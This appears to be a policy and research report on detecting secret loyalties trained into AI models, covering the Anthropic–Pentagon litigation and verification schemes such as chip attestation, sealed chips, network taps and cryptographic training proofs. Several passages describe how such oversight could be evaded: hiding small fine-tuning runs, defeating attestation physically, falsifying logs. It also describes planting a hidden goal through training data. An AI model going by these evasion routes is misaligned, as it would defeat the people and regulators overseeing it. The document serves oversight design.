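Judge Lin relied heavily on the timing. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised Claude while the two restrictions were in force. It first raised the idea that Anthropic was a supply chain risk after the dispute was in the newspapers. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the only memo justifying it emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

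The D.C. Circuit's majority rejected the retaliation claim and held that Anthropic could be a supply chain risk even if it meant no harm. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but found that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes this to the word "manipulate", which the majority held does not always imply bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the law's definition of a supply chain risk covered Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

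The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against "hostile foreign actors" into one covering every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

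### The case for distrusting the vendor

The Pentagon argued that a company that can alter a model is a risk. It warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

The first part of that argument failed in California, where Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. A deployed copy of Claude does not change. To replace it, Anthropic has to deliver a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test first.

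But a lab doesn't need access after delivery if it has already trained the behaviour into the model. The government's lawyers turned to this argument, saying Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". This is essentially the danger of a secret loyalty, and it might escape the tests Anthropic described, which compare the model's answers with expected ones. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

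The majority also had some evidence that Anthropic's design choices affected government work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One incident in the California record involved the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic had meant any harm or that the agency was unhappy with how the company fixed the problem. Even so, a military commander could reasonably worry about an unexpected refusal.

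The Pentagon was right that it could not see what a lab had trained into a model, but this was equally true of its other AI suppliers, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. A lab secretly planning to betray the Pentagon would have done better to accept its terms and avoid attention, so Anthropic's open refusal was poor evidence of a hidden plot. An independent record of how each lab trained its models would address the Pentagon's concern better than excluding one lab.

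The majority's interpretation could make such records harder to enforce. If training a model to refuse certain tasks can make its maker a supply chain risk, a lab might lose Pentagon work for obeying its own training rule. Such a rule might, for example, require every model to refuse to help an official evade legal limits on his power. The Pentagon would still have to give a national security reason for excluding the lab, but the majority left it largely to the president and the defence secretary to balance such risks.

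### Powers over both companies

Several government powers affect a lab and its compute provider at once, whereas the usual argument for provider monitoring assumes that the two companies want different things, or at least fear different penalties.

| Power | Hold over the lab | Hold over the provider | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and exclusion | AI contracts and access to contractors | Government cloud contracts | Courts can review exclusions but tend to defer on security |
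| Export licences | Ability to use advanced chips abroad | Chips for foreign data centres | Courts have little power to review licence decisions |
| Antitrust | Partnerships and mergers | The same deals, seen from the other side | The government must eventually prove its case |
| Defense Production Act | Orders to supply the government | Orders to put government work first | Its use to make a lab retrain a model is untested |
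| Surveillance law | Secret orders for data | Secret orders for data | It does not clearly authorise false training records |

The Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages for acts that result from obeying an order under it. Companies would therefore have in advance some of the immunity that Congress gave the telephone companies after the fact. The protection probably would not cover concealing a secret loyalty, but a company's lawyers would have an argument that it does.

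An official may be able to influence a lab without a formal order. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, point out that companies in heavily regulated industries learn to anticipate what regulators want. If a lab expects a model more favourable to the government to win it faster approval or a better contract, it may bias the model without being asked. A provider could decide which runs to question in the same way. As with tacit collusion between companies, there would then be no order for a court to cancel.

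### Who could resist

In one of the two cases, courts were quick to protect Anthropic because it knew exactly what the government had done to it, which the president and the defence secretary had announced on social media. If a lab and its provider both agreed to a secret request, neither would sue, and outsiders would struggle to show that the request had harmed them. Dillingham and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court found the pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing (the right to bring the case), without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

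Congress could hold hearings, demand records and refuse to grant immunity. Members of both parties criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But in 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies immunity even after the press had exposed the programme. Its inquiries may also become harder to keep secret. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* reports that a new executive order requires contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress. If that is accurate, a committee that asked a cloud provider for its usage records might alert the officials it was investigating, much as the reported Nimbus clause would alert Israel.

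Foreign customers can switch suppliers. According to the same newsletter, France said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace the American software company Palantir with a French supplier. Poland bought Palantir's military system in November but insisted on keeping the servers and data under its own control. Controlling the servers protects a customer's data and may prevent the supplier from switching the system off, but it would not reveal whether the supplier had trained a loyalty into a model before delivering it.

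A cloud provider in another country might be harder for the American government to silence, and its own government might support it. But it still needs American chips, so export licences give Washington some influence over it. A lab working secretly for the American president would have strong reasons to train its models in the United States.

### Evaluators who work for the executive

Government testing of models might not solve the problem. Dillingham and colleagues argue that the bodies best placed to test American models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch. These include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA, which runs voluntary model testing under a June 2026 executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast. Such bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to a lab or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty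 to the president who oversees them.

The argument is weaker because the executive branch is not a single person. Career staff may object or leak, and the military would not want its systems to favour one official over the chain of command. A new president's evaluators would also be eager to find loyalty to the previous president. That is a deterrent if power changes hands normally, but the most dangerous loyalty would help a president stay in office.

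Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team that answers to Congress and has legal authority to test the models the government uses. Until Congress creates one, they want independent researchers to test commercial models, since many officials use the same versions as the public. These tests would miss models made for national security work, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. Congress's team would also need access to the models' internals. In one experiment Dillingham and colleagues cite, auditors with the model's weights and training data found a planted goal, while a team that could only question the model did not.

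The same conflict of interest affects where a provider should send its reports. If the law required it to report unapproved training runs only to the Commerce Department, a president who had asked for such a run could make sure nobody acted on the report. The provider could send a second copy to a congressional body or a state regulator. The law would also have to state that no secrecy order can block that copy, and that no later promise of immunity covers a provider that fails to send it. Congress could still repeal those provisions, but it would have to do so in public.

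## Hardware attestation when the data-centre operator is not trusted

Sending a provider's report to two authorities doesn't help if the provider has falsified it. Some researchers hope to get evidence from the chips themselves through remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running, and someone elsewhere checks it. Cloud companies already offer this to customers who worry about hackers or the cloud company's own staff. Attestation is harder to use against collusion, because the company that holds the chips would be helping its customer deceive whoever checks the statement.

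### How remote attestation works

A chip built for attestation contains a private key that should never leave it. When the machine starts, a small permanent program calculates a hash of the next piece of software before running it. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the number. Each piece of software then does the same for the next until the whole system is running.

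The chip combines these hashes in a register, a small store that software can add to but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value, m)

where m is the hash of the latest piece of software and H is the function that calculates hashes. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a tampered component can't later restore the value that an honest start would have produced.

A verifier elsewhere then sends the chip a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from replaying an old statement. The chip signs this number together with the value in the register. To confirm that the signature came from a real chip, the verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's key. This certificate leads back to a master key that the manufacturer keeps. The verifier then compares the register with the value that approved software should have produced.

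The root of trust is the key and circuitry on which every attestation from the chip depends. If the manufacturer certified a key that was not inside a chip, whoever held the key could use an ordinary computer to sign anything, and the verifier would not notice.

### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation shows that a particular program started on a genuine chip. A regulator could approve a monitoring program that records the size of every training job and hashes of its code and data. The program could also block any large job that lacks a digital signature from the lab's board. The lab's chief executive could not then start a large job on that chip without the board's approval, unless they defeated the chip's security or obtained the board's key.

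*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes this kind of monitoring among six ways for states to check each other's AI work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think features built into the chips could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but list several unsolved problems. For example, a lab could disguise its training code so that even a verifier who knew the chip was running genuine system software couldn't tell what job it was doing.

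An attestation also gives no information about chips that don't attest. Suppose 90,000 of a site's 100,000 chips attest. At the speed in Heim and colleagues' example, the other 10,000 would need 540 days to perform 10^26 operations, so they would be poorly suited to hiding a run that large. But they would be more than enough to fine-tune an existing model, and the verifier would know they existed only if someone had independently counted all the chips.

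Approved code can also do harm, because a standard training program works the same way whether or not someone has slipped examples into the data that teach the model to favour the chief executive. A hash identifies the data file the lab used, but somebody still has to read the file to find such examples.

### Who has to be honest

The verifier relies on the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, the engineers who sign its software updates and the people who reviewed the approved program. With Nvidia's GPUs, it also relies on a second chip company, because attestation depends on a protected environment in an accompanying Intel or AMD processor, according to SecurityWeek.

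A chip from an independent maker makes collusion harder. If Microsoft's leaders wanted to forge attestations from Nvidia chips, they would need an accomplice at Nvidia or a way to break the chips' security. Nvidia would risk its reputation with every other customer by helping. But it isn't disinterested, because the large cloud companies are among its best customers and it profits when labs train more.

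Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic and train models on chips they designed themselves. If the provider also controls the root of trust, the executives who agree to hide a training run are in charge of the engineers who hold the signing keys. Those executives could order a software update that leaves certain jobs out of the log, and the chips would correctly attest that they were running the provider's official software.

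Attestation from such a chip can still expose a lab that is deceiving the provider, or a technician acting alone. It also means a cover-up needs help from the people who guard the signing keys. A regulator could make it more useful by requiring the provider to publish a permanent list of the hashes of all the software it signs, so that a special version would either appear on the list or fail the verifier's check. This would not help if the provider had built a secret weakness into the chip.

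### Physical access by the operator

Researchers have shown that someone with physical access can defeat the protections on recent Intel and AMD processors, and can use this to defeat attestation on Nvidia's GPUs. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its guarantees. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its technology for shielding cloud customers' programs.

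This limit is reasonable for a commercial product, because most cloud customers worry about hackers and dishonest administrators and trust the cloud company to keep its buildings secure. But a provider has physical access to its own machines. If its leaders are the suspects, the verifier needs protection that neither Intel nor AMD claims to offer. Someone from outside the company would have to guard the machines, or at least be able to tell if anyone had opened them.

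### The dispute over Anthropic's security policy

In November 2025 this problem led to a public argument about whether Anthropic was keeping its security promises. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safety and security measures. The company also promised to resist a range of attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

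Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking that promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, so copies of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are in many of their data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered an espionage team to steal the weights, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights without much difficulty.

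Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied the same protections in its partners' clouds as everywhere else, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that the host companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft, at least until AI became far more capable. He was more worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

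The argument about scope was over the meaning of "insider". In May 2025, Anthropic had amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Previously, the footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Habryka thought "insiders" meant Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that including people at the host companies would expand the exception from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky had understood the word to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and he doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such access.

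Another participant defended the cloud companies' security, pointing out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. The Nitro evidence is reassuring about a dishonest employee, or even an executive who tries to use the system as it stands, but less so about a company whose leaders decide to change the system.

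### Later versions of the policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Its published summaries of the changes up to May don't mention executives at host companies, although Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses more on the lab's own leaders. It recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, labs should restrict or monitor employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". These controls should account for the possibility of unauthorised changes to a model. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

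For the same stage, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that conflicts with its published principles. Such a log would be most useful against a chief executive if someone outside the company could compare it with an independent record of the chips. The provider might supply that record, but the outsider would then have to trust the provider.

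### How likely an executive is to take the risk

Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth attempting within the next year, and about a 50% chance that at least one of them had a team capable of it. He did not derive these guesses from a record of similar thefts.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even this was far too high. He argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft's market value would far exceed any possible gain. Habryka answered that executives under enough pressure do sometimes commit felonies. He compared the theft to the Volkswagen emissions fraud, from which he thought the company had much less to gain.

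Habryka agreed that stealing a rival's weights was not yet a good bet for Microsoft, but to show how that might change, he imagined a future in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model. If the theft raised the chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, it would be worth 3% of Microsoft's value on average, or about $108 billion at its end-of-2025 valuation. With a 10% chance of discovery, the theft would pay unless discovery cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value.

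Collusion offers the provider much less than theft does, since hiding a lab's training run doesn't give the provider a better model. In the earlier example of a provider with a 10% stake, silence about a skipped safety test was worth $1 billion. If the chance of exposure is 10%, a loss of more than $10 billion on exposure would outweigh that gain. $10 billion is less than 0.3% of Microsoft's value. Fear for its share price should therefore deter a very large provider from collusion more than from theft, unless it has as much money tied up in the lab as Microsoft has in OpenAI. A smaller provider such as CoreWeave has less market value to lose.

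The threat of prosecution is weaker in collusion, however, because the lab's leaders consent, whereas Habryka's case is a theft from the lab. Hodak had in mind the US law against stealing trade secrets, which is of little use if their owner takes part willingly. Prosecutors would need another offence, such as filing false records with a regulator.

Collusion is also easier to hide than theft. A lab that fears theft will encrypt its weights, watch for unusual access and complain if it finds any, but leaders who are colluding with the provider can give it the passwords it needs and tell their security staff to ignore the alarm. Encryption that protects the lab from its provider then helps both companies keep secrets from the regulator. The Volkswagen comparison fits collusion better than theft, because Volkswagen also deceived its regulators about its own product.

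### Sealed chips

Several groups have designed systems for checking AI training without trusting the data-centre operator. Most of these systems are meant for use between rival states, such as the United States and China. If they were used on a lab and its provider, the two companies would take the place of the suspected state, and a regulator would take the place of its rival. The regulator's task is easier in one respect, because it may have legal power to enter the data centre and question the staff.

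*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see everything entering and leaving the chip. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the keys it uses to sign statements, and it could also destroy the chip. The second processor could report on training runs or block those that break a rule. For example, a rule could require several states to approve any large new run. The same mechanism could require approval from the lab's board and a regulator.

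The verifier would still have to trust the people who designed and built the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and warn that similar flaws in a physical enclosure could be even harder to find. They suggest making the designers justify every choice to people who distrust them. Alternatively, two rival groups could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors' results differed. Nobody could forge a result without compromising both processors, but the groups would still need an enclosure they both trusted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the second processor should ideally withstand physical attacks that get through the enclosure.

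Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors at the factories and thorough tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If a factory has secretly altered n devices, the chance that the testers pick at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of testing at least one altered device is 1% if ten are altered, 63% if 1,000 are, and almost 100% if 60,000 are, the number needed for the giant run in Heim and colleagues' example. The testers would also have to recognise the alteration.

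Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an increase from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost to pay for duplicate parts would be tolerable. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the cost of a finished system.

### Checking declared work against the total

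Baker and colleagues combine six methods so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the rest. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, external taps on the network cables, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

The sensors would support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The lab declares its jobs, and the verifier repeats parts of them on a separate, secure group of machines to check that they are real. The verifier then adds up the computing the declared jobs should have used and compares the sum with the total estimated from the sensors. Any large difference suggests a hidden job.

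The accuracy of the estimate limits what this method can detect. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the verifier can estimate their total work to within 5%. The operator could use 5,000 chips' worth of computing for 90 days without creating a visible gap. At the speed in the earlier example, that is about 8 × 10^24 operations, or a twelfth of the old American reporting threshold. A lab could also hide a job by claiming that its declared jobs ran less efficiently than they did, which is why Baker and colleagues want better models of how much computing and power a given job should need.

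They expect that an operator could probably get round the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. The technical methods would require new sensors, secure machines for rerunning the jobs, and possibly replacements for chips that are not secure enough. The verifier would still have to trust the people who vetted and guarded this equipment.

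### Network taps and guarded buildings

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the data-centre operator, its government and all that country's companies as a single conspiracy, which is the assumption closest to collusion. It rejects trusted execution environments as the basis for verification because they rely on a single chain of trust, and a rival state would not believe that a chip company could resist its own government.

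In Cankaya's design, simple devices tap the cables that connect groups of AI machines to the outside world and hash all the data that passes through. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside the building. These computers repeat the work, check whether it was allowed and release only the verdict. Each side brings its own computer and monitors what the other side's computer sends out, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

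The only shared parts are simple enough for both sides to inspect, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres. Cankaya is pessimistic about anything more complicated. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals would both trust, and by Cankaya's account they failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

Random checks of the records are useful here because a conspirator has to pass every one to stay hidden. But a faulty machine could also cause a mismatch, and a provider caught with one false record would blame a fault. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

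The target is a system that can be added to existing machines within weeks or months for less than 10% of their price, ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built it yet. Cankaya also accepts that cameras, sensors or guards must watch the building, because an operator could otherwise run a cable around the taps. Someone other than the provider would therefore have to employ the guards, and that employer would have to be outside the executive branch if the government itself might want the hidden run.

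### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose using such proofs to show that a lab trained a model the way it declared.

Before training, the lab publishes hashes of the model's design, its data and its starting weights. During the run, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, while a tap records hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor can then challenge any step. The lab repeats that step and proves that its declared procedure produced both the published results and the observed traffic.

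Without the tap, a lab could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a physical device that the auditor owns. As an interim measure, they would accept a network card that attests to its own software, but the auditor would then have to trust the card's maker.

The researchers estimate that the method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this comes from forcing the chips to give exactly the same answer each time. They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight chips, so the estimate for a frontier model is an extrapolation. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom chips secure enough for verification. They also list 13 problems still to solve.

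So far the design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. It doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows, so a lab could plant a secret loyalty at that stage without invalidating the proof. If the lab put the loyalty into the pre-training data, the proof would still be valid, but the published hash would prevent the lab from later substituting clean data. An investigator with a court order could demand the original data and read it.

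| Design | Readiness | Stated cost | Who the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed chips (Petrie and colleagues; Aarne and Petrie) | Proposal; early versions may be less secure | 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, as an illustration | Designers, factories and whoever can change the rules |
| Six layers of checks (Baker and colleagues) | Methods that rely on people are nearly ready; technical ones need more research | New sensors, secure machines and possibly new chips | People who vet and guard the equipment |
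| Taps with repeated work on site (Cankaya) | Working draft | Target of under 10% of the hardware's price, ideally under 1% | Guards and inspectors |
| Cryptographic proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | About 36 months to a proof of concept | Estimated 2% to 10% of the training cost | Whoever installs the tap, or the maker of the network card |

### Small training jobs

All four designs are better at exposing a large training run than a small one. Aarne and Petrie note that a developer would have to compromise many chips to break rules on pre-training, but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning. In experiments so far, researchers have planted secret loyalties by fine-tuning small models. A lab's chief executive might therefore need only a few unmonitored machines to plant one.

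He would also need a copy of the model. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's weights before they leave a sealed device, so that only other approved devices can read them. If a lab kept every copy of a frontier model on such devices, the small job would have to run where the second processor could record it. But Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking into a single device may be enough to get the model out. The provider would have thousands of devices to choose from, and the lab's leaders could tell it which ones held the weights.

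## Audits, whistleblowers and legal duties that reach the provider

Most hardware that could catch a colluding provider has only been proposed, and the provider's leaders might help the lab get round it. Laws can act on those leaders directly, by punishing failure to report collusion, rewarding staff who report it or sending in outside inspectors. But so far, most laws on frontier AI apply to the company that trains a model, not the one that runs the machines.

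### Remedies for a provider with close ties to a lab

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider that screens labs for the government needs supervision too, including investigations and spot checks. The table combines these measures with their proposals for closely tied companies, and shows how strong each would have to be, on its own, to make reporting the better choice for the earlier example's provider with a 10% stake. That provider gained $600 million by reporting a skipped safety test and $1,000 million by staying silent.

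| Remedy | Part of the condition | Change needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny, spot checks and whistleblower schemes | Chance of exposure, p | From 10% to more than 20% |
| Licences, or access to chips, that depend on compliance | Penalty, F | From $4 billion to more than $8 billion |
| Rules on independence | Provider's stake, e | From 10% to less than 2% |
| Antitrust limits on partnerships | Stake, e, and contract profit, M | Removing the contract profit alone would only make the two choices equal |

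Revoking a licence to run large data centres would probably be the most severe remedy, because it would cost a big provider far more than $8 billion. But a regulator would hesitate to close a cloud that hospitals and government departments depend on, and the provider's leaders would know it. A licence covering only training runs above a certain size would be easier to revoke.

Spot checks require a list of sites. Executive Order 14110 required companies to declare any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At the H100's usual 16-bit speed, that is about 100,000 chips, so a site with 60,000 chips, as in Heim and colleagues' example, could have stayed off the list. They also suggest a registry of chip sales and transfers, which would give inspectors a chip count that did not come from the provider. The registry would be less reliable for Google and Amazon, because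 they design their own chips and fewer outsiders know how many they have.

Competition law as it stands is unlikely to separate labs from providers, since the authorities that examined these partnerships mainly looked at whether the provider controlled the lab. A rule on independence could instead cap the provider's stake in the lab. If the cap were 2%, Microsoft would have to sell more than nine-tenths of its OpenAI shares, so a government could impose such a cap much more easily on new partnerships than on existing ones.

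### What current laws require of a provider

To make the provider a useful check on a lab's leaders, a law would need to bind the provider, require it to report what it sees and protect its staff if they speak up. It would also need to make any auditor independent of both companies. None of the measures in the table does all of this.

| Law or proposal | Does it bind the provider? | Must the provider report what it sees at a lab? | Does it protect the provider's staff? | Must the auditor be independent of both firms? |
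|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only for models it trains itself | No | Not for reports about a customer, though general state law probably does | Requires no audit |
| California SB 813 | No, the scheme is voluntary | No | No | Independent of the assessed company and its affiliates |
| California AB 1405 | No, it binds auditors | No | No, only the auditor's staff | Possibly, because it bars any relationship likely to impair independence |
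| New York RAISE Act | Only for models it trains itself | No | No | Requires no audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only for models it trains itself | No | Apparently not for reports about a customer | Independent of the lab |
| EU AI Act | Only for AI it supplies itself | No | Yes | Requires no outside audit of models, but official experts must be independent of AI companies |
| US customer identification proposal | Yes, but it never took effect | Yes, for foreign customers | No | Requires no outside audit |
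| White House accord | Only companies that signed, and voluntarily | No | No | Each company hires its own external auditor |

The American state laws apply to whoever trains the model. According to FMG's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, for example, Illinois defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains or begins to train a frontier model, and puts many of the main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. If Microsoft trains a large enough model, it has duties for that model, but renting chips to OpenAI doesn't give it duties for OpenAI's models.

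Illinois has the strongest audit rule. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The audit also covers internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But an accounting firm that earned most of its income from Microsoft could apparently still audit OpenAI.

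California has two new laws that regulate auditors, but neither requires a lab to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the state designate expert "independent verification organizations", which must not depend on the assessed company "or its affiliates" for their operations or management. The law does not define "affiliates", so a court might decide that a minority shareholder such as Microsoft is not one. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) is broader and bars a registered auditor from an audit if any financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. That could include a large contract with the lab's cloud provider. The state has until January 2029 to set up the register.

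SB 53's whistleblower rules cover AI developers' staff whose jobs involve the most serious safety risks, so they would not normally protect a data-centre engineer who noticed something odd about a customer. But existing state law already protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to certain authorities, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. That law would probably protect a provider's employee in California who reported that a lab had broken SB 53. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, and Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for their own employees, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

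The European Union gives whistleblowers at cloud companies the clearest protection. Its AI Act defines a "provider" as the company that supplies the AI, so a cloud company has no duties under the Act merely because it hosts a lab's training. But since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected workers who report a breach of the Act at another organisation they deal with through their job. The directive expressly covers attempts to conceal a breach. An engineer in Dublin who reported that a cloud company had altered a lab's records would therefore have protection that a colleague in Texas might lack. The European Commission can also appoint experts to examine a model, and they must be independent of every company that supplies AI, which would include Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

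The only American measure in the table aimed at cloud companies never took effect. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a very large model. An advisory committee on telecommunications security had criticised the identity checks as ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to American competitiveness. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis of the AI reporting requirement, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). No final rule appears to have followed. Even if it had taken effect, the rule would not have required Microsoft to report on OpenAI or Amazon to report on Anthropic, because both labs are American.

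### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September 2026. The accord calls for controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method.

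Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the White House lunch where the companies agreed the accord, but they did not sign it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Two of the largest suppliers of computing to OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made no promises under it. Google and SpaceX signed, but their promises concern their own models, not the labs that rent their machines.

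The accord originally had no timetable. At a later meeting, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are mainly meant to prevent dangerous actions by models, such as breaking into computer systems, rather than misuse of the models by executives. A board committee could still ask its auditor to compare the lab's training runs with the provider's bill. At SpaceX, though, Musk has enough votes to replace the committee's members.

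### When helping a lab is already illegal

A provider that helps a lab break the law may be committing a crime even if no AI law mentions providers. Under US federal law, two parties commit conspiracy if they agree to commit an offence or defraud the government and one of them takes a step to carry out the plan. Anyone who deliberately helps with an offence can face the same punishment as the main offender. Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. If a federal law required labs to report their largest runs, a provider's executive who falsified the logs to hide one could face charges under all three provisions.

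Keeping quiet is legally much safer. Someone who knows about another person's federal felony normally commits a crime only by taking an active step to conceal it. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the Islamic State use their ordinary services. A provider that rented out chips and asked no questions would make a similar argument, and might well win unless a law required it to report.

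Securities fraud law also bars a lab or provider that sells shares from deceiving investors about anything important. In Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta, in 2008, the Supreme Court considered suppliers that had helped a customer deceive its investors. The cable company Charter had arranged to overpay two suppliers for set-top boxes. They returned the extra money by buying advertising from Charter, which recorded the payments as revenue. The court decided that Charter's investors could not sue the suppliers, because the investors had not relied on anything the suppliers did or said.

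A lab could similarly reward a provider by overpaying for computing, and the lab's investors would face the same obstacle if they sued the provider. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still pursue a company that knowingly or recklessly helps with a fraud. The provider's own shareholders could also sue if it misled them.

Little of this applies if the lab has broken only its own policy. Breaking an internal rule is not normally an offence, so a provider that helps is not normally assisting one, and an agreement to hide the breach is not necessarily a criminal conspiracy. SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, but it caps penalties at $1 million per violation and applies them to the developer, not to a supplier that helped. It also does not require the lab to follow rules it left out of its framework, such as an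 unpublished requirement for board approval.

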